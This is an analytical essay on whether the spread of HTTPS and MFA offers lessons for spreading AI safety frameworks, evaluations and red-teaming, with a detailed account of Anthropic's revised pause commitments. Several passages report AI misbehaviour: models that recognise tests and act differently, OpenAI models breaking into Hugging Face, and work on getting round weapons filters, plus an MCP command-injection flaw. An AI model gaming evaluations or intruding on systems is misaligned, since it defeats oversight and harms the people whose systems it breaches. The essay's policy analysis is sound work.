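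### HTTPS on badly run and fraudulent sites

The 2013 study examined sites that already had HTTPS and found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured. A count of HTTPS sites would have included all these sites, even those that some visitors could not open. Automation prevents many of these mistakes. According to Aas and colleagues, nearly all sites that run on Caddy, a web server program that obtains and renews its own certificates, use HTTPS with modern encryption settings.

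Automated certificate issuance did not help with fraud, because criminals could also get genuine certificates for their look-alike addresses. For years browsers showed a padlock beside the address of every HTTPS page, and people learned to look for it before typing a password. Many thought the padlock meant that the site was honest, when it meant only that the connection to whoever ran the site was encrypted.

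As fraudulent sites moved to HTTPS, the padlock became misleading. Chrome dropped the word "Secure" from HTTPS pages in 2018 and replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023. Free certificates made fraud slightly easier, and Aas and colleagues acknowledge a continuing debate about whether Let's Encrypt has harmed some aspects of web security. But the old prices were a weak barrier, since a criminal could easily have paid the $69 GoDaddy charged for a certificate in 2015.

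Certificate authorities also sold a more expensive kind of certificate, for which staff examined a company's registration documents. These certificates were meant to give visitors more protection, but research found that visitors neither noticed nor understood the difference, and browsers began to remove the special indicators for them. In early 2019 more than 83% of the hundred most popular sites still used them, although they made up only 18% of all trusted certificates. They added little protection, because an attacker who got a basic certificate for a bank's address from a careless authority could use it even if the bank had bought the more expensive kind.

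### Strong and weak forms of MFA

A company that sends codes by text message and one that issues passkeys can both truthfully tell an insurer that they use MFA. The texted codes are much easier to steal. A thief can capture them with a fake site, or persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card and then receive them.

| Method | Stops a thief who has only the password | Stops a fake site that passes on the sign-in | Stops a thief who takes over the phone number |
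|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | Yes | No | No |
| Code from an app | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phone prompt | Usually; the user may approve it by mistake | Not if the user approves it | Yes |
| Passkey | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes that the account has no weaker fallback.

Headline figures for MFA combine methods that resist fake sites with weaker ones such as text-message codes, which are still much safer than a password alone. In Okta's data for January 2025, at most one in five workforce users of MFA signed in with a method that resists fake sites.

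### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading AI developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Companies made a broader promise at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also promised accountable governance and public transparency. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory was to publish a framework for severe risks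 by the following summit, in France in February 2025.

Several companies had already done so. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026. The table covers the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, with the institute's reviewers' findings in the right-hand column.

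| Developer | First framework | Reviewers' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | The most detailed framework, but a pause now depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Requirements can change in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Earlier pause commitments effectively void |
| Meta | February 2025 | Pause commitments weakened |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Nobody has defined authority to act on the thresholds |
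| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None | Some credit for signing general safety commitments |

Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu.ai) both signed in Seoul, but two years later neither had published a framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argues that its open models let each customer build the controls it needs, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. That is a reasonable argument about safeguards in customers' products, but it doesn't cover what Mistral would do if it found that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Once Mistral had published the weights, no customer's controls would stop a stranger from using the model.

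### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic chose capability thresholds in advance and tested its models against them. If it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed protections called ASL-3, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals from stealing the weights. If Anthropic could not provide them immediately, it would look for interim measures that were just as protective. If it found none, it would withdraw the model or, if the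 weights were not secure enough against theft, delete them. It also promised not to train an equally capable or stronger model until that security was in place.

The promise has changed a good deal since 2023. In the table, the original wording comes from a quotation in PC Gamer and the latest from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Anthropic's words | Exception or condition |
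|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Its rules require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe |
| May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |
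| July 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay such a model if all its relevant rivals can make that case and it has not yet matched them. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that it doubles the pace of AI progress.

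The second of these promises can easily fail to apply in practice, even if the company acts in good faith. The company must have strong evidence about every rival with a highly capable model, so one secretive or careless developer is enough to stop the promise from applying. In any other situation, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The rewrite, which took effect in February 2026, also removed a step before that bar. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic no longer promises to write this case, although Williams and Freund note that its new Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground. Anthropic also moved protection against theft by the most capable governments from its own commitments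 to its recommendations for the industry.

### Anthropic's reasons and the criticism

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that some safeguards were beyond any single company, citing a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

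The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway, but the evidence had not convinced its own staff, so the company could hardly use it to persuade governments or rivals to act.

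Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could have forced the company into very expensive measures or a pause. Unclear tests strengthen that incentive, because somebody can always find a respectable argument that the model is still well short of the threshold.

Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. A Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think such commitments by any lab are worthless.

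Anthropic's 2025 policy opens by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote on page 13 makes an exception in case rivals are careless. The footnote is attached to a paragraph about how the company changes its policy. This makes it unclear whether the old promise was ever binding. Anthropic did disclose the exception, but critics can fairly say that few people would have found it.

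Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the footnote to avoid pausing, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option, because the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to understate its contribution to the danger. They also credit the company for keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and promising to try to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

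An honest weak promise is probably better than a strong one nobody means to keep. But Anthropic credits its old pledge with pushing it to build filters for chemical and biological weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. A list of things a company would do if its rivals did them too is less likely to prompt that sort of effort.

Its replacement is a published list of goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. Anthropic judges its own progress. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways round its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was specific enough for the public to see what Anthropic had promised,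 but outsiders have to take its word for the result.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other leading developers have also weakened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, which makes its commitment to halt development at the "Critical" tier less firm than it sounds. They also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. The institute campaigns on AI as well as assessing developers, but Anthropic's own documents confirm its reading of that company's case, which is the best known.

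In a June 2026 report, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That month Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause.

All these offers to pause depend on other companies, and in practice other countries, pausing at the same time. The Future of Life Institute notes that no company has agreed to go first, and that none of the proposals settles what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. If five developers each promised to pause as soon as the other four did, all five could keep their promises without ever pausing.

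### Pauses that no pledge required

Developers have still held back models since weakening their pledges. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company postponed training to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to public release and limits on use by employees. Amodei mentioned earlier delays of both kinds, so there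 was probably more than one pause. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, having already moved dozens.

Anthropic's published policy did not require the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The delay goes slightly further than the company's prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as saying that it would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading in a company that had been public for 11 days is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that investors always punish caution.

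A voluntary pause has limits. Anthropic will decide in January whether it has made enough progress, but it has not committed in advance to the standards it will use. Amodei also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic is trying only 14. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low to justify racing ahead to set an example for others.

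### Evaluations that reveal little

A framework does nothing until a test shows that a model has reached a threshold, so poor tests undermine every other promise in it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that even the leading companies had not run trials to measure how much their current flagship models help people with a dangerous task. Such trials are slow, as Anthropic's experience shows, but without them a developer has to infer the danger from what the model knows.

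Hardly any company had its safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish their findings. Payment alone need not compromise a test, since companies also pay the accountants who audit them. But testers who cannot publish have no way to warn others if the developer ignores their results.

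OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. If a model might misuse its access to the company's systems, those weeks are among the most important to check. OpenAI was, however, the only developer to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use.

Many frameworks also leave unclear what would happen after a bad result. Most thresholds are not numerical, and Meta does not disclose some of its own. xAI has published thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. An outsider counting safety frameworks would score xAI the same as a company whose tests can stop a launch.

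Relaxing a rule does not always make testing worse. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring full assessments after six months of accumulated model improvements instead of three. It said the shorter interval had led teams to focus on running tests often instead of improving them. That is plausible, but nobody could tell from the frequency alone which schedule found more problems. Test results are also harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested.

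### Why certificates rarely lapse and policies often change

A site owner who has set up automatic certificate renewal has to do something to stop it. Aas and colleagues report that in early 2019 only 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came after the old certificate had expired. If renewal fails, browsers warn visitors and the owner soon hears about it. Most of the work and expense of HTTPS comes during setup, so the owner has little to gain from dropping it later.

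Making a pledge to pause requires almost no sacrifice, and keeping it requires none until a model reaches the threshold. The developer must then make the whole sacrifice at once, possibly while a rival is about to release something similar. The people who decide whether to honour the pledge can also rewrite it, and they have the strongest reason to do so at that point.

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, four of them in the five months after the February 2026 rewrite. Many of the changes were clarifications, and some strengthened oversight, such as an April revision that let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, request external reviews of Risk Reports. But in May 2025, the month it first put its ASL-3 protections into effect, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard it had to meet, leaving out sophisticated insiders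 such as an employee with lasting access to the systems that hold the weights. The company argued that a small number of employees made little difference to the risk of weapons misuse. That may be correct, but a certificate authority could not have changed its own rules this way, because browser makers also set and enforce them.

Site owners can also commit to HTTPS in a way that is hard to reverse. Strict Transport Security, the setting that American agencies had to turn on, stays in a visitor's browser for a fixed time, often a year. If the owner abandons HTTPS before then, returning visitors cannot open the site. The owner can cancel the setting only by sending the cancellation to each browser over a working HTTPS connection.

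A developer could bind itself in a similar way by agreeing that any weaker version of its framework would take effect only after, say, six months, or with an outside body's approval. Anthropic's board has to approve changes and consult the Trust, but the Trust cannot veto them. In its 2025 policy, the company promised to publish each new version before it took effect, while the 2026 policy allows publication on the same day.

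## Whether the lessons carry over to AI

A developer that delayed any weakening of its safety framework would be copying one feature of HTTPS. A more ambitious argument is that the methods that spread HTTPS will also spread evaluation, red-teaming and safeguards among AI companies. It rests on six premises:

1. Free tools, defaults, gatekeepers' rules, publicity and law caused HTTPS to spread.
2. People agree on what the AI practice is, and outsiders can check who has adopted it.
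3. The cost of adopting it can fall almost to zero.
4. Some gatekeeper can require it and gains by doing so.
5. Companies that adopt it lose little to rivals that don't.
6. There is time for it to spread before the worst harm occurs.

Premise 1 is about the history of the web. The other premises are about AI, and each could be true of a deployer, such as a company with an AI assistant for insurance claims, but false of a frontier developer.

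Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, come closest to making this argument. They credit Let's Encrypt, browser warnings and the US federal requirement with spreading HTTPS, and propose equivalents for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI agents to outside tools. Under their proposals, free software could scan and certify the servers that offer these tools, MCP's official software could warn users before an agent connects to an uncertified server, and large companies and government agencies could require certification. They add that none of this works without a technical definition of the secure practice, which many important features of MCP still lack.

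### What caused the growth of HTTPS

Netscape created HTTPS in 1994, mainly to protect card numbers, and for years most sites that used it encrypted only their payment and login pages. After a user logged in, the site gave the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identified them, and the browser sent it back unencrypted with every later request. Anyone listening on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie and take over the account.

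In October 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser that let people with no technical skill take over the accounts of people using Facebook, Twitter and other sites on the same open Wi-Fi network. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, moved all its users to HTTPS within weeks, according to the *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*. Facebook added HTTPS as an optional setting in January 2011 and Twitter did the same in March, according to announcements quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018). Firesheep probably made these companies act sooner, but it did not start the trend, because Gmail had made HTTPS its default nine months before Firesheep's release.

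In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing how widely the US National Security Agency monitored web traffic. Wikipedia said it would speed up its move to HTTPS because the agency seemed to have targeted the site. Google began encrypting searches by people who had not signed in, and Yahoo encrypted its mail service. Facebook also finished making HTTPS its default that summer, but it had begun in November 2012, so the leaks cannot have been the original reason. Kaufman, who worked for Google when the history appeared in 2018, thought the leaks mainly changed the opinions of engineers, who had seen HTTPS as protection for sensitive pages. Afterwards, many more of them wanted it everywhere.

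The response to the leaks, which *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński et al., 2016) calls an "encryption rush", came from large companies. Silicon UK reported figures from the traffic management company Sandvine showing that the encrypted share of internet traffic rose from 2.29% to 3.80% in the United States in 2014, and from 1.80% to 10.37% in Latin America. Fortune (April 2015) attributed most encrypted traffic to Google, Facebook and Twitter. More than half of page loads in Chrome were still unencrypted that year.

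Search ranking looks like a weak cause of HTTPS adoption. Google announced in *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) that it would slightly favour HTTPS sites in search results, affecting fewer than 1% of searches. Felt and colleagues, some of them Google engineers, wrote only that this encouraged adoption "in theory". Two years later, Google (2016) reassured site owners that moving to HTTPS had a negligible effect on ranking, and quoted a marketing director at the retailer Wayfair who had seen no meaningful change. Owners who believed this had no reason to switch for ranking, although the 2014 announcement may still have persuaded some.

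Technical obstacles also disappeared in these years. A server that hosted many sites at one internet address used to have trouble with HTTPS because it had to present a certificate before the browser sent the name of the site. A 2003 addition to the protocol solved this, but only for devices that supported it. Kaufman reports that Android versions without support still made up 41% of the total in July 2013, 6% in July 2015 and less than 1% in June 2017. Hosting companies with thousands of small sites at one address would therefore have struggled to offer them all HTTPS in 2010, even with free certificates. Advertising held back larger sites, since a newspaper could not finish moving to HTTPS while its ads arrived unencrypted. Google planned to encrypt most of its display ads by the end of June 2015.

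Let's Encrypt opened to the public that December. Aas and colleagues, its founders, followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular throughout the period:

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | Not yet open |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

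The share of these sites without HTTPS fell from 44% to 14%. Let's Encrypt can explain only part of that fall, judging by figures from Aas and colleagues, who say it has been responsible for significant growth in HTTPS. The number of sites without HTTPS had already fallen by almost 6,000 when only 330 used Let's Encrypt. It fell by 41,780 over the whole period, so even if every Let's Encrypt customer had been new to HTTPS, more than 11,000 sites must have obtained certificates elsewhere.

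Among popular, long-lived sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, 75% had previously had a certificate from another CA. Manousis and colleagues had already seen some popular sites leave expensive CAs for the free service in its first year. If the 75% applies to the 30,229 sites in the table, only about 7,600 were new to HTTPS, or 18% of the fall. This estimate is rough because Aas and colleagues give the number of long-lived sites using Let's Encrypt as 94,000 in one place and 30,229 in another.

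The service mattered much more outside this group. Aas and colleagues found that most of the sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had never had HTTPS, and Aertsen and colleagues found that it was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market. These sites have few visitors, which is why the service secured only 3.6% of the connections measured in Firefox, even though it had issued more of the valid certificates than all other CAs combined.

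The largest fall in the table came between February 2017 and January 2018, soon after Chrome and Firefox began warning about insecure login pages. This timing is consistent with warning labels pushing popular sites to switch, but free certificates, restricted browser features and falling technical obstacles were also factors in those months. Google was behind several of these methods. It ran Chrome and Google Search, and its *Say “yes” to HTTPS* notes that Chrome was a leading sponsor of Let's Encrypt.

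Premise 1 holds in a modest form. HTTPS probably needed deliberate promotion, since other internet protections without the same support, such as DNSSEC, have spread slowly. Bucknall and colleagues add that RPKI, which protects internet routing, has only recently reached half its potential coverage. But nobody can say how much of the growth in HTTPS each method produced. Scandals probably pushed the big platforms to adopt it, browser pressure pushed the popular sites that could afford certificates, and Let's Encrypt brought in the small ones. The effects are easier to separate in Microsoft's record with MFA, where free access alone achieved little.

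Copying a single method for AI, such as free testing software, is therefore unlikely to achieve the result that HTTPS had. Scandals cannot be part of a plan either, although the Hugging Face hack has already had some of Firesheep's effect by leading OpenAI to ask for a stronger law.

### Whether people agree on what to spread

HTTPS has had a published standard since 2000, and any browser can tell whether a site uses it. There is much less agreement about AI evaluation, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as "an emerging science and immature field". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies of how to evaluate AI. Some of the studies used "evaluation" to mean a narrow procedure for measuring performance, and others used it to mean an assessment of risks to society.

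Even a careful test of an AI model may not measure what it should, because the model may recognize the test and behave differently. An insecure website can't detect a scan and turn on encryption in response. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

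Some critics doubt that the usual practices are the right ones to spread. The computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) objects to centring regulation on tests before release, because he thinks what a system does in use matters most. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes security, which enforces a boundary that the owner has drawn, from safety, which means that people face no intolerable risk. On this view, safety frameworks mostly provide security. Every frontier developer could adopt one and enforce it perfectly, and the public might still be in danger because the boundary was in the wrong place.

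A defender of the analogy can reply that HTTPS was not settled either when sites began to use it. The encryption protocol that Netscape released in 1995 had serious flaws, and engineers replaced it in 1996 and again in 1999. Sites adopted the habit of encrypting pages with whatever method was currently best. Microsoft's red team similarly argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that nobody can guarantee a safe AI system, so the aim should be to make attacks cost more than they are worth by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

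A more serious difficulty is that HTTPS may be an unusually successful example. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, looks at cybersecurity standards as a whole. In the 1960s, when computers first allowed several people to use them at once, defence and intelligence agencies worried about keeping classified data from ordinary users. Many experts thought the solution was to write security standards and test products against them. Sixty years later, Baker calls this approach "at best a partial success" and suggests that its failures may show how AI standards will fare.

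One of those failures was the Orange Book, a set of US government criteria for evaluating commercial computer systems. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) recounts that the government and vendors invested heavily in these evaluations, then largely abandoned both the criteria and the theory of security behind them. Lipner offers the story as a warning to people who want to mandate better cybersecurity. Evaluating a frontier model resembles an Orange Book evaluation more than a certificate check, because specialists have to judge a complicated product against criteria that may not match how people use it.

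People who know cybersecurity well disagree about whether adaptable standards are the remedy. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House, argues that cybersecurity matured by turning good practice into standards that could adapt, and that AI can do the same. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2024) considers this flexibility a weakness. NIST's guidance on software consists of permissive, open-ended frameworks, and Choi doubts that courts can use them to decide what reasonable care requires. If Choi is right, NIST's AI framework is less likely to help victims prove negligence, as Kierans and colleagues hope it could, because a standard loose enough to survive changes in technology may be too vague to show that anyone has violated it.

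Deployers have an easier task because their products have particular uses. In Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, experts on genome editing and nanoscience say that risks become easier to assess once a technology has a specific application. Toymakers can agree that a teddy bear should not explain how to light matches, and anyone who buys the bear can check that it doesn't. Checking more complicated products requires information from the model's developer, which deployers rarely receive, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). So premise 2 could become true for deployers one industry at a time.

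Outsiders mostly cannot test frontier AI models freely. Developers control who gets access, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). But there is more agreement on giving outsiders access than on any particular test. In March 2026, METR carried out what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work with a developer's live internal systems. A new Illinois law will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The public can easily confirm whether an outside team got access, so the practice could spread before anyone agrees on the perfect test, though access would not guarantee that the team looked in the right places.

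### Whether the cost can fall far enough

Some AI checks could be nearly as cheap as issuing a certificate. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of MCP servers that restrict who can use them. Of those tested, 96.6% had a flaw in how new programs register with the server, such as one that lets an attacker intercept authorisation codes. Software can check thousands of servers for known flaws like this without anyone reading each result.

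Testing how a model behaves is harder to automate than issuing certificates because attackers keep inventing new methods. Let's Encrypt certificates have to be renewed every 90 days or less, but each renewal is the same as the last. Microsoft has put some of its red team's methods into a tool for customers, the AI Red Teaming Agent, which should save deployers part of the expense of testing. In a Microsoft podcast, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, compared the team to an indicator light, which shows that something is wrong but leaves the full examination and repair to other people. A free testing tool has the same limit. Certbot installs the certificate as well as requesting it, whereas a small company that learns its chatbot gives dangerous advice still has to work out how to stop it.

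Premise 3 is therefore partly true for deployers. They could get free checks for known faults, but not a free judgement about whether a product suits its users. The premise is false for frontier developers, but that matters less because companies that train the largest models can afford tests costing millions of dollars. Delay is a bigger problem for them than cost, and free software does little to prevent it.

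### Who gains by enforcing it

Google had commercial reasons to promote HTTPS. Aas and colleagues note that internet providers were using unencrypted traffic to profile their customers and insert advertisements into pages. Google sells advertising, so encryption protected its business as well as its users. Google also gave up little by pressuring insecure sites.

Some of the companies best placed to be gatekeepers for AI safety practices would also bear the burden of adopting them. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose eight leading members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say over the protocol. Together they could make safe settings the default for tens of thousands of servers, as browser makers did for websites.

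An episode in April 2026 suggests why the lessons might not carry over to AI. OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes a command from a settings file straight to the operating system, so an attacker who could alter the file could run any program. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings file is trustworthy, and that whoever builds the application is responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix, allowing only verified servers to run, would have stopped every existing server launched this way from starting. Chrome avoided similar disruption by waiting until few sites would be affected before it began asking users' permission to open insecure pages. Anthropic's position is defensible, but it leaves the work to many separate deployers, some of whom will not do it.

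Many deployers therefore have a gatekeeper, though it may prefer not to burden them. For frontier developers, the most likely gatekeeper is a government. RAND studied seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, as models for AI. In each, an oversight body, such as a federal agency or industry group, enforced common standards. American policy on frontier models has not gone that far. Mingyan Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a June 2026 executive order as the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models, but participation is voluntary.

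A government has a better motive than a cloud company because it gains by preventing a disaster. But it may also want its own developers to stay ahead of other countries', which would make it less determined to prevent one.

### What careful companies lose to rivals

A shop that moved to HTTPS bought a certificate, spent perhaps an afternoon on the work, and lost no customers to competitors that didn't switch. Many companies that deploy AI are in a similar position. An insurer that tests its claims assistant for a month may launch it later than a rival does, but customers choose insurers mainly for their prices and record of paying claims. Companies whose whole product is conversation, such as makers of AI companions, have more to lose, because a strict filter may drive away users who want fewer limits.

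Money and attention are bigger obstacles for small deployers than competition. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recalled in the same Microsoft podcast that British guidance once recommended defences fit for a nation-state to businesses that were living from week to week. Martin thinks no country has found a good way to improve cybersecurity in small firms. If AI follows the pattern of free certificates, small deployers will depend on their suppliers to protect them.

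Premise 5 is weakest for frontier developers, since what a developer loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do. Martin's experience suggests that legal requirements could help. Around 2018, British telecom companies asked the government to write its requests for expensive security work into law. Until then, a company's board could ask whether competitors were spending the money too, and its security staff had no good answer. Once the law covered everyone, the expense was much easier to justify.

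That remedy works when all the important rivals answer to one government, which frontier AI developers do not. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* concludes that any practical plan to slow AI progress needs a policy on China. It describes two policies that Dario Amodei has proposed together. One would hold back Chinese developers through export controls on chips and tighter security at American companies. The other is an agreement with China to test models before release and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. The first might provoke resentment that would make the second harder to negotiate.

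Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country does not become safer by removing safeguards to win the AI race. AI poses real national security dangers, in Abiri's view, but they call for stronger regulation. This is a good answer to a government that thinks safety rules help its rivals. It helps a single developer less, because a developer that agrees with Abiri could still lose customers by testing for longer than its competitors.

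### How much time there is

HTTPS still covered less than half of page loads in Chrome after about 21 years, then reached nearly all of them in about five more. The later period is the fairer comparison because the main methods for spreading HTTPS were in place by then. After a Microsoft campaign of similar length for MFA, most users still signed in without it.

AI products spread much faster than the early internet did. Bucknall and colleagues put the number of MCP servers at more than 70,000 about 15 months after its launch, a scale that the early internet took roughly two decades to reach. Within eight months, MCP's designers also had to keep a risky feature so that existing software would work. The first method for registering programs with restricted servers appeared in March 2025, and developers found it so hard to implement safely that the November version introduced another. The November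 version still accepts the old method.

This is the best reason to act early, but early choices have risks too. Baker observed that rules carry the "DNA" of the moment when people write them, and Microsoft's other experts agreed that rules are hard to undo. The safest practices to settle early are those unlikely to change, such as checking who is connecting to a server, reporting incidents and giving outside evaluators access. Benchmarks and capability thresholds will probably need frequent revision.

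Vykhrest (2025) argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that AI companies can save time by learning from social media companies, which took years to set up a formal way of sharing information about terrorist content. If AI companies agreed beforehand how to warn each other, one that found a new way around its safeguards could alert the others much sooner.

Companies that deploy AI probably have enough time for good practices to spread, in the sense that they can usually withdraw a bad product and learn from the mistake. People will still be hurt in the meantime, as Firesheep's victims were. Roman Yampolskiy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) accepts the comparison with cybersecurity for AI systems that do narrow tasks but rejects it for AI with general, human-level abilities. Victims of a security failure usually lose money or privacy, and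 engineers can repair the fault, but Yampolskiy thinks the first failure to control a general AI might leave nobody able to learn from it.

If Yampolskiy is right, the standard for success also changes. Encrypting 95% of page loads protects people on nearly every page they visit, but if eight of nine frontier developers controlled their models reliably, the ninth could still cause a catastrophe that affected everyone. Microsoft's red team would answer that perfect safety is impossible, so the only realistic aim is to make failures harder to cause. That is true of ordinary misuse, but it offers little reassurance if a single failure could be irreversible.

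Frontier developers do have one advantage over websites because there are so few of them. Let's Encrypt needed years to reach hundreds of millions of sites, while a single law or agreement could cover every frontier developer in a country at once. Somebody would have to enforce it, though, because not every company kept the promise it made in Seoul.
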